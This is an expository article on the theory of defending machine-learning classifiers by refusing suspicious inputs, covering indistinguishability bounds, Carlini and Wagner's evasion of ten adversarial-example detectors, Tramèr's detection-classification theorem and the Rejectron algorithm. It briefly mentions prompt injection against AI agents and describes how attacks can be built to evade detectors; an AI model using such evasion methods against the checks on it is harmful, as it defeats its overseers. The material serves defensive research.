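# Abstention and indistinguishability in defences against adversarial examples

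## Wrong answers, refusals and attacks that look natural

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or built to make a machine-learning model answer wrongly. Researchers first studied these inputs in image classifiers and later found similar attacks on language models, in which a prompt gets the model to ignore its safety training. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) discusses AI agents that read documents and web pages for a user, where an instruction embedded in the text can turn the agent away from its task.

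One way to protect a model is to let it decline to answer. This helps only to the extent that the defender can tell hostile inputs from ordinary ones. Otherwise, the defender must either refuse ordinary users too or answer the attacker. Two lines of theory study how much protection a given number of refusals can provide. One grew out of learning theory around 2020, and the other uses tools from cryptography and dates from 2024.

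### Errors on natural and on hostile inputs

A classifier assigns a label to every input, such as "allowed" or "explicit" to an image. Here h is the classifier that a learner produces, and f is the true labelling, which gives the correct label for each input. Ordinary inputs come from the natural distribution P, which also supplied the training examples. The error of h on P is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) when x is drawn at random from P.

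The number of training examples a learner needs to make that error small depends on how rich the class of possible labelling rules is. The usual measure of richness is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension d, the size of the largest set of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules that label one interval of the number line positive and everything else negative have d = 2. They can give two points all four combinations of labels, but they can't give three points all eight, because no interval contains the outer two and misses the middle one. When d is finite, a number of examples roughly proportional to d is enough for a given accuracy, whatever P is. Several of the guarantees for learners that refuse hold only when d is finite.

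A small error on P does not guarantee a small error on inputs from elsewhere. Suppose h errs on 1 in 100 natural inputs. An attacker, meaning whoever chooses the test inputs, needs to find only one of those errors and can then submit it repeatedly, making h wrong every time. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, conclude from this that a classifier that must answer every input cannot guarantee a low error rate on arbitrary test inputs. They add that some inputs are so far from every training example that the training data does not determine their labels.

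Most research on adversarial examples restricts the attacker more tightly. The attacker must start from a natural input and may change it only slightly, for example by shifting the brightness of each pixel by an amount the eye does not notice. Such a small change normally leaves the true label alone, so there is no dispute about the right answer. But the restriction excludes some real attacks, such as when spammers lay large coloured rectangles over explicit images to get them past a filter. It also excludes unfamiliar inputs that arise without an attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes. The phrase "arbitrary test inputs" covers all of these cases.

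### Refusing everything and refusing nothing

A selective classifier is a classifier h together with a set S of accepted inputs. It answers h(x) if x lies in S and abstains otherwise. The idea goes back to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. On a given distribution, a selective classifier's error rate is the probability that an input lies in S and h labels it wrongly, and its refusal rate is the probability that an input lies outside S. If the defender refuses an input that h would have labelled wrongly, it counts as a refusal and not as an error.

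A defender can easily reduce either number to zero by ignoring the other. Refusing every input prevents all errors, even on the worst test set an attacker can devise, but makes the system useless. A defender who refuses nothing never turns away an ordinary user, but an attacker who has found one mistake can get it accepted every time.

A serious defence must therefore meet two conditions, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that it rarely refuses or flags natural inputs, which rules out refusing everything. A flag marks an input or a batch as suspicious but does not necessarily withhold the answer. Soundness means that the defence either answers hostile inputs correctly or refuses or flags them. A defence that refuses nothing is unsound unless h makes no mistakes that the attacker can find.

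In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) define a defence that judges a whole batch of q inputs at once. The model must have error at most ε on the distribution P, and the defence must not flag a batch drawn from P. For any batch from an attacker within a fixed limit on computation, either the defence must flag the batch or the model must err on at most a fraction 7ε of its inputs. With ε = 0.01, an attacker's batch can therefore go unflagged with a 7% error rate without breaking the guarantee.

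Completeness limits refusals only on P, because refusing the attacker's inputs may be right. PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2020, therefore requires the sum of errors on the test distribution Q and refusals on P to be small.

### The distinguishing game

Whether a defence can be both complete and sound depends on how different hostile inputs look from natural ones. Głuch and colleagues make this precise with a game from cryptography. A sender tosses a fair coin and draws an input from P on heads, or from the attacker's distribution Q on tails. A test, which is any procedure that reads an input and outputs a single bit, receives the input and guesses how the coin fell. Blind guessing wins half the time, so a test that wins with probability 1/2 + γ is said to have advantage γ. The two distributions are γ-indistinguishable for circuits of size N if no test of that size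 has an advantage greater than γ. Circuit size, the number of elementary logic gates, is used here as a measure of running time.

The same test has another score, the gap between its alarm rates. Let u be the share of natural inputs that it calls hostile and v the share of the attacker's inputs that it calls hostile. On heads it wins with probability 1 − u and on tails with probability v, so overall it wins with probability

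½(1 − u) + ½v = ½ + ½(v − u).

The gap v − u is therefore twice the advantage. A test that raises the alarm on 30% of natural inputs and 40% of hostile ones has a gap of 0.1 and an advantage of 0.05. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, derive the same factor of two for cryptographic attack games in general. Many authors, including Boneh and Shoup, use "advantage" for the gap itself, so advantages reported in different sources can differ by a factor of two.

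The limit on what counts as a feasible test is partly subjective. Boneh and Shoup suggest 10,000 computers running for ten years as an upper limit for a patient and well-funded adversary. Their formal definition is cruder. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of every polynomial as the security parameter grows. Some results on attacks and defences depend on whether one party has quadratically more computation than the other. Those results use an explicit size budget N because a quadratic difference makes no difference to whether an algorithm runs in polynomial time.

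### Statistical and computational indistinguishability

Two distributions are statistically indistinguishable if no test, however slow, separates them to any useful degree. This is measured by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all inputs x. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input. *A short introduction to provable security in symmetric cryptography* (Karpman, 2023) proves that no test achieves a gap larger than this distance, and that a test achieves exactly this gap if it answers "hostile" only when Q(x) is greater than P(x). To run that test, a defender would need complete knowledge of both distributions and perhaps time exponential in the length of the input, whereas real defenders have samples from P and finite computing power.

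Computational indistinguishability covers only tests that run within a computing budget. Statistically close distributions are also computationally indistinguishable, but the converse does not hold in general. *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability* (Goldreich, 1990) shows that efficiently sampleable distributions can be far apart statistically and still look alike to every efficient test if and only if pseudorandom generators exist. Efficient sampling matters here because an attacker has to produce the inputs, not merely define them. A pseudorandom generator is an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. Suppose it stretches 128 bits into 256. Its outputs make up fewer than one in 10^38 of all 256-bit strings, so a test with unlimited time could list them all and would almost never mistake a random string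 for an output, while an efficient test would do hardly better than chance. Goldreich stressed that nobody knew whether such generators exist, though modern cryptography assumes they do.

Public-key encryption is an example closer to the attacks themselves. Anybody can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. Encryption must be randomized, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts. Otherwise an eavesdropper could encrypt each candidate message and compare the result with the ciphertext. The encryptions of the bit 0 and the encryptions of the bit 1 do not overlap, because decryption recovers the bit, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1. Yet without the secret key, no efficient test can identify the bit noticeably better than chance.

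Fully homomorphic encryption, which Gentry introduced in 2009, also lets anyone compute on encrypted data. Given an encryption of x, anyone can produce an encryption of C(x), for any procedure C, without the secret key and without learning x or C(x). A model can therefore turn an encrypted question into an encrypted answer. Cryptographers regard the existence of fully homomorphic encryption as a stronger assumption than the existence of ordinary public-key encryption. Głuch and colleagues build an attack that uses fully homomorphic encryption to hide the feature that makes an input hard, so that the input looks ordinary.

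### What a refusal can buy

The following inequality is this reference's own calculation, and it needs only the definitions already given. Treat the refusal rule as a test in the distinguishing game, one that answers "hostile" whenever it refuses. Suppose it refuses a share r of natural inputs and a share a of the attacker's. The gap a − r is twice the rule's advantage. If the rule fits within the size budget N, and the attack is γ-indistinguishable from P for that budget, the advantage is at most γ, and so

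a ≤ r + 2γ.

Suppose next that the model, if it had to answer everything, would err on a share e of the attacker's inputs. Refusals do the most good when every one of them lands on an input that the model would have got wrong. Even then they remove at most r + 2γ from e, which leaves

share of the attack that is wrong and accepted ≥ e − r − 2γ.

If e = 0.30, r = 0.02 and γ = 0.01, the rule refuses at most 0.04 of the attack and answers at least 0.26 of it wrongly. To lower the 0.26 bound to 0.05, a defender needs 0.30 − r − 0.02 = 0.05, which gives r = 0.23 and means refusing nearly a quarter of all natural inputs.

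| Natural inputs refused (r) | Attack refused, at most | Attack wrong and accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.28 | 0.30 | 0 |

Refusing one more percentage point of natural inputs adds at most one point of protection, so when attacks are rare, a defence must refuse many natural inputs for each error it prevents. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 natural inputs and 1,000 hostile ones a day. Raising r from 0.02 to 0.23 lowers the minimum number of accepted errors from 260 to 50, but it also refuses 210,000 more natural inputs, or 1,000 for each error removed. The actual ratio may be worse, because the bound assumes that the model refuses only inputs it would get wrong. If a rule with r = 0.23 refuses a quarter of the hostile inputs regardless of whether the model would err on them, the model still answers 0.225 of the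 hostile inputs wrongly.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a statistical counterpart, in which the refusal rate on any distribution Q is at most the refusal rate on P plus the total variation distance between the two. One can draw from Q by drawing from P and then changing the result with probability equal to that distance. The rule can then refuse the result only if it refuses the original draw or the draw was changed. This bound holds for every refusal rule, however slow. It is trivial when the distance is close to 1, as it is for the encryptions of 0 and 1, but the computational version still gives a useful bound there because 2γ is close to 0.

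They also give a version for attackers who only change how often inputs appear. Among inputs that Q makes at most Λ times as likely as P does, refusals make up at most Λr of the attack. Suppose a model errs on 10% of natural inputs, and an attacker triples the frequency of those errors and scales everything else down to match. Then e = 0.30, and a rule with r = 0.02 refuses at most 0.06 of the attack, so errors get through on at least 0.24 of it. This attack needs no encryption, but the attacker must have a way to find the model's errors.

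A defender may also avoid the computational inequality by using more computation than the amount for which the attack is indistinguishable, because the inequality applies only to refusal rules within the budget N.

### What has to look natural

In this subject, attack inputs are "indistinguishable" if a program can't tell them from natural ones. Looking natural to a person isn't enough, because a photograph with a few altered pixels may look untouched to the eye and still be easy for a program to pick out. The term here describes inputs rather than models, although related work on backdoors studies tampered models that no efficient inspection can tell from honestly trained ones.

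Gluch and colleagues judge whether an attack looks natural from the defender's own outputs. The defender answers each input in a batch and can separately flag it. They then compare the expected share of inputs flagged in the attacker's batch with the expected share in a natural batch. The attack is indistinguishable if these two shares nearly agree for every defender within the budget, and the difference they tolerate corresponds to 2γ above. Neither trivial defence distinguishes the batches, since flagging everything gives a difference of 1 − 1 and flagging nothing gives 0 − 0. A difference in either direction counts, so a rule that flags hostile inputs less often than natural ones also tells them apart. A wrong answer still counts as an error even if the defender flags the input.

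Blending in is harder for a large batch of inputs than for a small one. A single natural-looking mistake, submitted a thousand times, may pass every test that examines one input at a time, but it fails a simple check for repeats across the batch. Conversely, as Gluch and colleagues observe, an attack that works with q inputs also works with fewer, because the attacker can send a random subset. The inequality also holds for batches if γ measures how well whole batches blend in and r and a are average shares of a batch.

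An attacker can usually fool defenders or blend in easily, but it is hard to do both with a single procedure that works against every defender within a budget. Inputs from far outside P that no small circuit answers correctly will stand out, while natural inputs blend in perfectly but are answered well by any decent model. The papers of 2024 and 2025 call a procedure that does both a transferable attack. The definitions do not settle whether one exists for a given task or how much computation the attacker and the defender would each need.

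## 2017 to 2022: Detectors for small perturbations

By 2017 researchers had proposed many ways to make neural networks classify adversarial examples correctly, and most had failed. Several groups turned to detecting adversarial examples so that the defender could refuse them. This looked easier because a detector doesn't need to find the correct label.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave a general reason for optimism about detection. They argued that hostile inputs must follow a different distribution from the training data, because the model would otherwise classify them correctly. The distributions do differ. If a model errs on 1% of inputs from the training distribution P and on 90% of inputs from the attacker's distribution Q, the total variation distance between P and Q is at least 0.89. But this bound comes from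 testing whether the model is wrong about an input, and a defender who could run that test would already know the right label. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether a defender can detect the difference by any practical means.

### A test for batches and a label for single inputs

Grosse and colleagues first tried a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of inputs came from the same distribution. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a function's averages over the two sets, among all functions in a fixed family. The test flags a batch if resampling the data rarely produces a difference that large by chance. It flagged about 5% of natural batches.

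They ran the test on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), Android apps and blood measurements from people with and without breast cancer, and counted a batch size as sufficient only if the test detected the attack in all 200 repetitions. Depending on the attack and the dataset, the test needed between 10 and 100 adversarial inputs, and usually 50. One attack, which targeted decision trees and changed about one pixel per digit, escaped detection even with 500.

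A test that flags a whole batch is less useful than one that judges each input. The defender learns that the batch contains something hostile but not which input it is, and must either refuse the whole batch, including the natural inputs, or answer all of it. A service that answers each query as it arrives may have no batch to test. The attacker can also dilute the batch with natural inputs. If only a tenth of the batch is hostile, the difference between the averages shrinks to a tenth of its previous size. Chance variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so the test needs roughly a hundred times as many inputs, or 5,000 where 50 were enough before.

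A detector for single inputs can also test batches, because the defender can count how many inputs it flags. Suppose it flags 5% of natural inputs and 15% of hostile ones. It would then flag about 50 inputs in a natural batch of 1,000 and about 150 in a hostile one, a difference large enough to tell the two batches apart easily. The same detector works poorly on single inputs, because it misses 85% of the hostile ones.

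To judge inputs one at a time, Grosse and colleagues trained the model to put adversarial examples in an extra "outlier class". On the digits, it caught more than 99.7% of the examples from a fast attack that changes the whole image, and 84% of those from a slower attack that changes few pixels. However, it also put 0.5% of natural digits in the outlier class, and its accuracy fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. The extra class was less effective on Android apps, where it didn't stop the attack but raised the average number of features the attacker had to change from 2.3 to 5.8 per app.

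In one of their own experiments, a model trained only on examples from the fast attack detected fewer than 10% of those from the slower one. It had learned to recognise one particular Q, but soundness requires a defence to work against any Q the attacker chooses.

### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, including both of the above. Three used a second neural network to recognise attacks, and three looked for statistical traces in the image or inside the network. Two compared distributions, and the last two checked how the network's answers changed when the image was blurred or the network was randomly altered. Carlini and Wagner considered an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but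 not the trained detector.

The fully informed attacker defeated all ten detectors. Five added no protection, three forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes, and two helped only on simple datasets. On digits, for example, the outlier class caught 98.5% of the attacks by someone unaware of it, but the fully informed attacker succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger than those needed against an undefended model. An attacker who knew the method but not the trained model still succeeded 98% of the time.

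On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the outlier class had to flag 40% of natural images to catch 70% of attacks, even when the attacker was unaware of it. The gap between the alarm rates was 0.30, which is an advantage of 0.15. The most resilient of the ten detectors randomly switched off parts of the network and measured how much the answers varied. It forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, but people still couldn't see them.

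Carlini and Wagner concluded that designers must show that their detector withstands an attacker who knows how it works and tries to evade it. Success against a fixed collection of attacks shows little, because a real attacker can adapt to the defence. They also asked designers to report false alarms, preferably by giving the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and to test on more than the MNIST digits. One detector had worked on MNIST only because the border pixels of natural digits are almost always exactly zero and the attacks of the time changed them, a difference that disappeared on CIFAR-10.

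The two-sample test also failed against their stronger attack, with 100 digits and even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that such attacks defeat their approach, and added that the attacks take more computation. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure and blamed the way the test compared images. The earlier version used a generic measure of similarity, left it untuned, and assumed that hostile inputs were independent of one another. When they compared images by the features that a trained classifier extracts, and tuned the measure to the incoming data, the test detected the attacks, mostly in sets of 500. It also detected attacks designed to evade a fixed version of it. The two distributions therefore differed, even though the earlier test could not tell them apart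 with 10,000 images. The improved test still works only on sets of images, so it cannot identify which ones are hostile.

All these rates come from small networks and the attacks of their time, so they are not estimates for current systems.

### From a detector to a classifier at half the distance

Breaking individual detectors does not show whether the next one will hold. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021; ICML 2022), Tramèr proved a theorem about all detectors for small perturbations.

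Here a detector is a classifier that may also refuse to label an input. It is robust on a natural input x at distance R if it labels x correctly and, for every input within distance R of x, either gives that same label or refuses. Refusing x itself counts as a failure, so a detector can't succeed by refusing everything. An ordinary classifier is robust on x at distance R if it gives x's correct label to every input within distance R of x. For both, the robust error is the share of inputs from P on which the model is not robust.

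Suppose a detector mislabels or refuses a share α of natural inputs and has robust error β at distance R. By the theorem, one can then build a classifier that never refuses, with error at most α on natural inputs and robust error at most β at distance R/2.

Given an input z, the classifier first runs the detector and returns the label if the detector gives one. If the detector refuses z, the classifier searches all inputs within R/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. If it finds none, it guesses.

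To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust at distance R on a natural input x, and an attacker moves x by at most R/2, to z. If the detector accepts z, its label is correct, because z is within R of x. If it rejects z, the search will find an accepted input, since x itself is accepted and lies within R/2 of z. Any input x′ that the search finds is within R/2 of z and therefore within R of x, so the detector labels x′ correctly too. The classifier therefore labels z correctly in both cases.

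A number line makes this concrete. Let the natural inputs be 0, with the label "allowed", and 10, with the label "explicit". The detector answers "allowed" up to 1 and "explicit" from 9 upwards, and refuses everything in between. An attacker who starts at 0 must move 9 units to get a wrong answer, and the same holds in the other direction from 10, so the detector is robust at R = 8. The theorem promises a classifier that is robust at distance 4:

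- The detector refuses the input 4. The classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted inputs only between 0 and 1, and answers "allowed".
- The detector refuses the input 6. The search runs from 2 to 10, finds accepted inputs only between 9 and 10, and gives "explicit".
- At 5 the search runs from 1 to 9 and finds both labels. But 5 is more than 4 units from either natural input, so the theorem promises nothing there.

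The example also shows that losing half the distance is unavoidable in general. The point 5 lies at distance 5 from both natural inputs and can have only one label, so no classifier is robust on both at that distance. A detector that accepts only 0 and 10 is robust at every distance below 10, so refusing inputs can double the distance a defender covers.

Tramèr compares the result to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because changing 000 to 111 takes three flips. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearer codeword. A receiver who can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

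The search is easy on a number line but infeasible in general for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255. If the attacker may change each number by up to 8, the classifier has to search changes of up to 4, which gives nine options per number and more than 10^2900 images. When the detector is a neural network, the images it accepts among these form no simple shape, so no known shortcut always finds an accepted image. All the extra computation happens when the classifier answers, and it needs no training examples beyond those used to train the detector.

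Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance R/2 can be used to build a detector for distance R. The detector rejects any input within R/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. The proof uses a point halfway between the natural input and the altered one, which exists for the usual distances between images but not for every measure of distance. The detector also rejects natural inputs that lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, so its accuracy on natural inputs may be no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy.

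### What published detectors were claiming

The theorem gives a quick check on any detector. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy at some distance, as claimed, then a slow but fully specified classifier has 90% robust accuracy at half that distance. That implied accuracy can be compared with the accuracy of the best known classifiers.

Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. Only error rates were available for many of them, so he subtracted the false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary mistakes from 100% to get a cautious estimate of robust accuracy. For example, Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported a CIFAR-10 detector with 20% false alarms, 19% missed attacks and 5% ordinary mistakes, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The table compares this detector with the outlier class and with detectors by Miller and colleagues (2019) and Roth and colleagues (2019).

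| Detector | Dataset | Claimed robust accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 98% | 94% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 66% | 79% |

In 12 of the 14 cases, the claims implied a classifier more robust than any then known, but none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Most had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr thought weak evaluations were a more likely explanation than a major advance in so many simple detectors. Raghuram and colleagues also claimed protection on digits against perturbations larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest one of a different class, which is plainly implausible even without a theorem.

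The audit makes a claim suspect but doesn't refute it, because the implied classifier may take impractically long to run. Unlimited computation might make robust classification easy, and then a good detector would be no surprise. Tramèr replies that data seemed to be the bottleneck. He cites a proof by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) that, for one artificial task, more robustness requires more examples however much computation is available. He also points out that the standard training method reached 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and fell short only on new ones. This is good evidence about the methods of 2021, but it doesn't prove that computation can't help.

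Defences with mathematical guarantees offer a cleaner comparison, because a weak attack can't inflate their robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy when each pixel value could change by up to 4, and a certified detector had 37% for changes of up to 8. When these limits were doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. These results are close to what the theorem predicts, but Tramèr gives the agreement less weight because it is already clear that more computation helps with certification.

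### Efficient defenders and arbitrary inputs

The theorem shows that detection and classification need similar amounts of data, but it doesn't account for computing time, so a fast detector may exist even where every robust classifier is slow. Other researchers have constructed artificial tasks on which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard under cryptographic assumptions. Tramèr notes that his theorem doesn't imply that detection is hard on these tasks.

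Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* that the converse construction is also too slow to deploy. They use a faster rule based on the margin, the difference between a model's highest score and its second highest. Suppose the difference between any two scores can change by at most twice the distance an input moves. An attacker who moves an input by 0.5 can then change that difference by at most 1. If the move changes the label, the new margin is at most 1, because the new label's score started no higher than the old one's. Refusing every input with a margin of 1 or less therefore catches every such attack, even if the attacker knows the rule.

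Such a detector also refuses natural inputs with small margins. For ordinary networks, the provable limits on how fast scores change are too loose to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the rate for each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors refused every successful attack they tried within the permitted distance, with a formal guarantee for 62% to 82% of them. But at distance 0.5, one of these detectors also refused 93.6% of natural images. Training the network against attacks beforehand reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. Zhang and colleagues note that detectors without guarantees remain vulnerable to attackers who know about them, although some papers now report gains under such attacks. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), for instance, adding a detector raised one classifier's robust accuracy from 55.88% to 83.08%.

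The theorem also covers only attackers who start from a natural input and move it a limited distance. It requires a measure of distance for which two steps of R/2 never add up to more than R. The usual measure for a sticker or patch on an image, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't meet this requirement. If an input isn't near any natural one, there is nothing correct for the search to find. On the number line above, the detector confidently labels the input 500 "explicit", although the nearest natural input is 490 units away. The spammers' coloured rectangles also fall outside the guarantee, unless R is so large that natural images with different labels lie within R of each other.

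## 2020: Learning to refuse arbitrary test inputs

In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a model that puts no limit on how far an attacker may move an input, so the attacker may submit anything, including the spammers' coloured rectangles. The defender must still give few wrong answers and refuse few natural inputs. They proved that this is possible if the defender sees the whole test batch, without labels, before deciding which inputs to refuse. Nobody had previously proved such a guarantee for arbitrary P and Q, even for rules as simple as intervals on a line.

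### Why the defender must see the batch

If a defender fixes the accepted set S in advance, an attacker can use the repetition attack described earlier. The attacker searches for an input that S accepts and h gets wrong, then fills the test batch with copies of it. A more accurate model or a stricter refusal rule only makes the search longer.

A defender who sees the batch first can notice that it is filled with one input, or a tight cluster of similar ones, and refuse the cluster. The COVID-19 lung scans might form such a cluster even without an attacker, with each scan looking normal alone but the group looking suspicious.

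Their interval example shows why the defender needs both to be able to refuse inputs and to have the batch of test inputs. Suppose the true rule labels one interval of the number line positive and everything else negative, and natural inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The nine training examples are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, and all are negative. The positive interval must then lie below 10, between two neighbouring examples, or above 90, but the training data don't show which of these ten gaps contains it.

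- A defender who can't refuse has to guess a label in every gap. If it answers "negative" throughout, the attacker places the whole batch inside the positive interval, and every answer is wrong.
- A defender who can refuse but can't see the batch must prepare for an attack in any of the ten gaps. It can be safe only by refusing all of them, which means refusing practically every natural input.
- A defender who sees the batch can refuse selectively. Suppose that 60 of 100 test inputs lie between 40 and 50, and no other gap holds more than 5. The defender refuses everything between 40 and 50 and answers "negative" elsewhere. Wherever the positive interval is, this gives at most 5 wrong answers, and it refuses only a tenth of natural inputs.

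The task is easier if the training data contains positive examples. If 40, 50 and 60 are positive, the interval must start between 30 and 40 and end between 60 and 70. Refusing to classify inputs in those two gaps prevents every error, even without the batch.

In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) state the general result that a learner provably needs both refusals and unlabelled test inputs to give a guarantee of this kind. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the labelling rule the same.

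### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues call the task PQ learning. The learner receives n examples from P with their true labels and n unlabelled inputs from another distribution Q, which may be anything. It returns a model h and an accepted set S. Let r be the share of inputs from P that lie outside S, and let w be the share of inputs from Q that lie in S and that h labels wrongly. The learner succeeds if

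r + w ≤ ε.

A PQ learner for a class C of labelling rules must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ for every P and Q and every true labelling f in C. The δ allows for unlucky samples. The learner must also run in polynomial time, and the number of examples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

The definition puts no limit on a, the share of inputs from Q that the learner refuses. No such limit could hold in general, because Q may consist entirely of inputs that the training data gives no information about. But the bound given earlier implies that a is at most r plus the total variation distance between P and Q.

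This bound can be far too loose. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or not, trained on 100 equally common species. The test inputs come in equal shares from ten species, nine of them familiar and one new. Q exceeds P by 0.10 for the new species and by 0.09 for each of the nine familiar ones, so the distance is 0.91 and the bound allows the learner to refuse 91% of the test inputs. But a learner that refuses no natural inputs has to accept all 100 familiar species, so it can refuse only the new one, which makes up 10% of the test inputs.

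Bounding r also has the practical advantage that a defender can measure it, by setting aside some natural inputs and counting how many of them S excludes. Measuring w in the same way would require labels for inputs from Q, so without them the defender has to rely on a proof.

A PQ learner can cover several test distributions at once. A defender with unlabelled samples from k distributions can run the learner on an even mixture of these and P, with a target of ε/(k + 1) instead of ε. If the error rate on the mixture is at most ε/(k + 1), the error rates on its k + 1 components add up to at most ε. Since P is one of the components, the model also stays accurate on natural inputs.

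### How Rejectron chooses what to refuse

A defender who knew both distributions could refuse every input that is more than 1/ε times as likely under Q as under P. This would refuse less than a fraction ε of natural inputs. On the accepted inputs, h would err at most 1/ε times as often under Q as under P, so if h had error ε² on P, r + w would be at most 2ε.

However, the defender has only samples, and they may reveal almost nothing about the two distributions. Suppose that either P and Q are both uniform over all 256-bit strings, or each is uniform over one half of a random split of the strings. The distributions are identical in the first case and don't overlap in the second. But unless the defender draws roughly 2^128 samples, it will almost certainly see no string twice in either case, so it can't tell the cases apart.

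Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, doesn't try to estimate the distributions. It looks for places in the test batch where the training data leaves the label open:

1. Train h by finding a rule in C that labels every training example correctly. At least one exists, because f is in C.
2. Begin by accepting every input.
3. Among the rules in C that agree with h on every training example, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most accepted test inputs.
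4. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, refuse every input on which they disagree, and return to step 3. Otherwise stop.

In the interval example with ε = 0.05, h can be the rule that labels everything negative. A rule c that labels only inputs between 40 and 50 positive agrees with h on all nine training examples and disagrees with it on 60 of the 100 test inputs. Rejectron therefore refuses inputs in that range. In the next round, no rule that fits the training data disagrees with h on more than 5 of the remaining test inputs, so the algorithm stops.

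Kalai and Kanade give a small example where Rejectron succeeds but a seemingly simpler method fails. The simpler method trains a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and refuses whatever is clearly a test input. In the example, the inputs are points in the plane, and every rule in C draws a straight line through the origin and labels one side positive. The training inputs are two opposite points, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The test batch contains these and also (0, 1) and (0, −1). The training labels don't determine the labels of the two new points, so the defender should refuse them. But every line through the origin that avoids the points puts (1, 0) and (−1, 0) on different sides, so no rule in C can separate the training inputs from the new ones. Rejectron can refuse the new points because it can find two rules in C that agree on the training points and disagree on the new ones.

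To search C in step 3, Goldwasser and colleagues assume an oracle, a subroutine that takes any labelled dataset and returns the rule in C with the fewest errors on it. They build a dataset that contains each training example n + 1 times, with the label that h gives it, and each accepted test input once, with the opposite of h's label. A rule that contradicts h on even one training example makes at least n + 1 errors, which is more than it could avoid by fitting all n test inputs. The oracle therefore returns a rule that agrees with h on the training data and disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible, as step 3 requires.

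### Why few errors and few refusals remain

The true labelling f is one of the rules that Rejectron searches, because it is in C and agrees with h on every training example, which both label correctly. Wherever h is wrong about an accepted test input, f disagrees with h. If such errors made up more than a share ε of the batch, f alone would be enough to keep the search going. When Rejectron stops, they therefore make up at most ε of the batch. This part of the proof doesn't use probability and holds for every possible batch.

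Goldwasser and colleagues bound the refusals using the fact that Rejectron never refuses a training example. A rule that accepts all n training examples should also accept most other natural inputs, because they come from the same distribution. If the n training examples are shuffled together with n fresh natural inputs, and a fixed rule refuses 20 of these 2n inputs, then it accepts every training example only if all 20 refused inputs are fresh. The chance of that is at most 2^−20, about one in a million.

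Rejectron doesn't use a fixed refusal rule, however, because it chooses what to refuse after seeing the data. The proof therefore has to cover every refusal rule that the algorithm could have chosen. Each round refuses more than a share ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and h and at most 1/ε other rules determine all the refusals. A class of VC dimension d can label 2n inputs in at most about (2n)^d ways, which limits the number of possible refusal patterns. Multiplying this number by the small probability for each pattern shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of fresh natural inputs that Rejectron refuses is at most

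(1/n) · [(2d/ε) · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)].

A smaller ε means fewer wrong answers, but it also allows more rounds and so more refusals.

### URejectron: the same search without labels

Goldwasser and colleagues describe an unsupervised version, URejectron, which chooses S without looking at any labels. In each round it searches for two rules in C that agree on every training input but disagree on many accepted test inputs, and refuses the inputs on which they disagree. They prove the same bounds for URejectron as for Rejectron on a test batch. The proof is nearly the same, because h and f are two rules in C that agree on every training input. A single S is valid for every f in C, so a defender can combine it with a classifier trained separately, including one that chooses among more than two labels. Their experiment, on handwritten letters, used a simplified version of URejectron.

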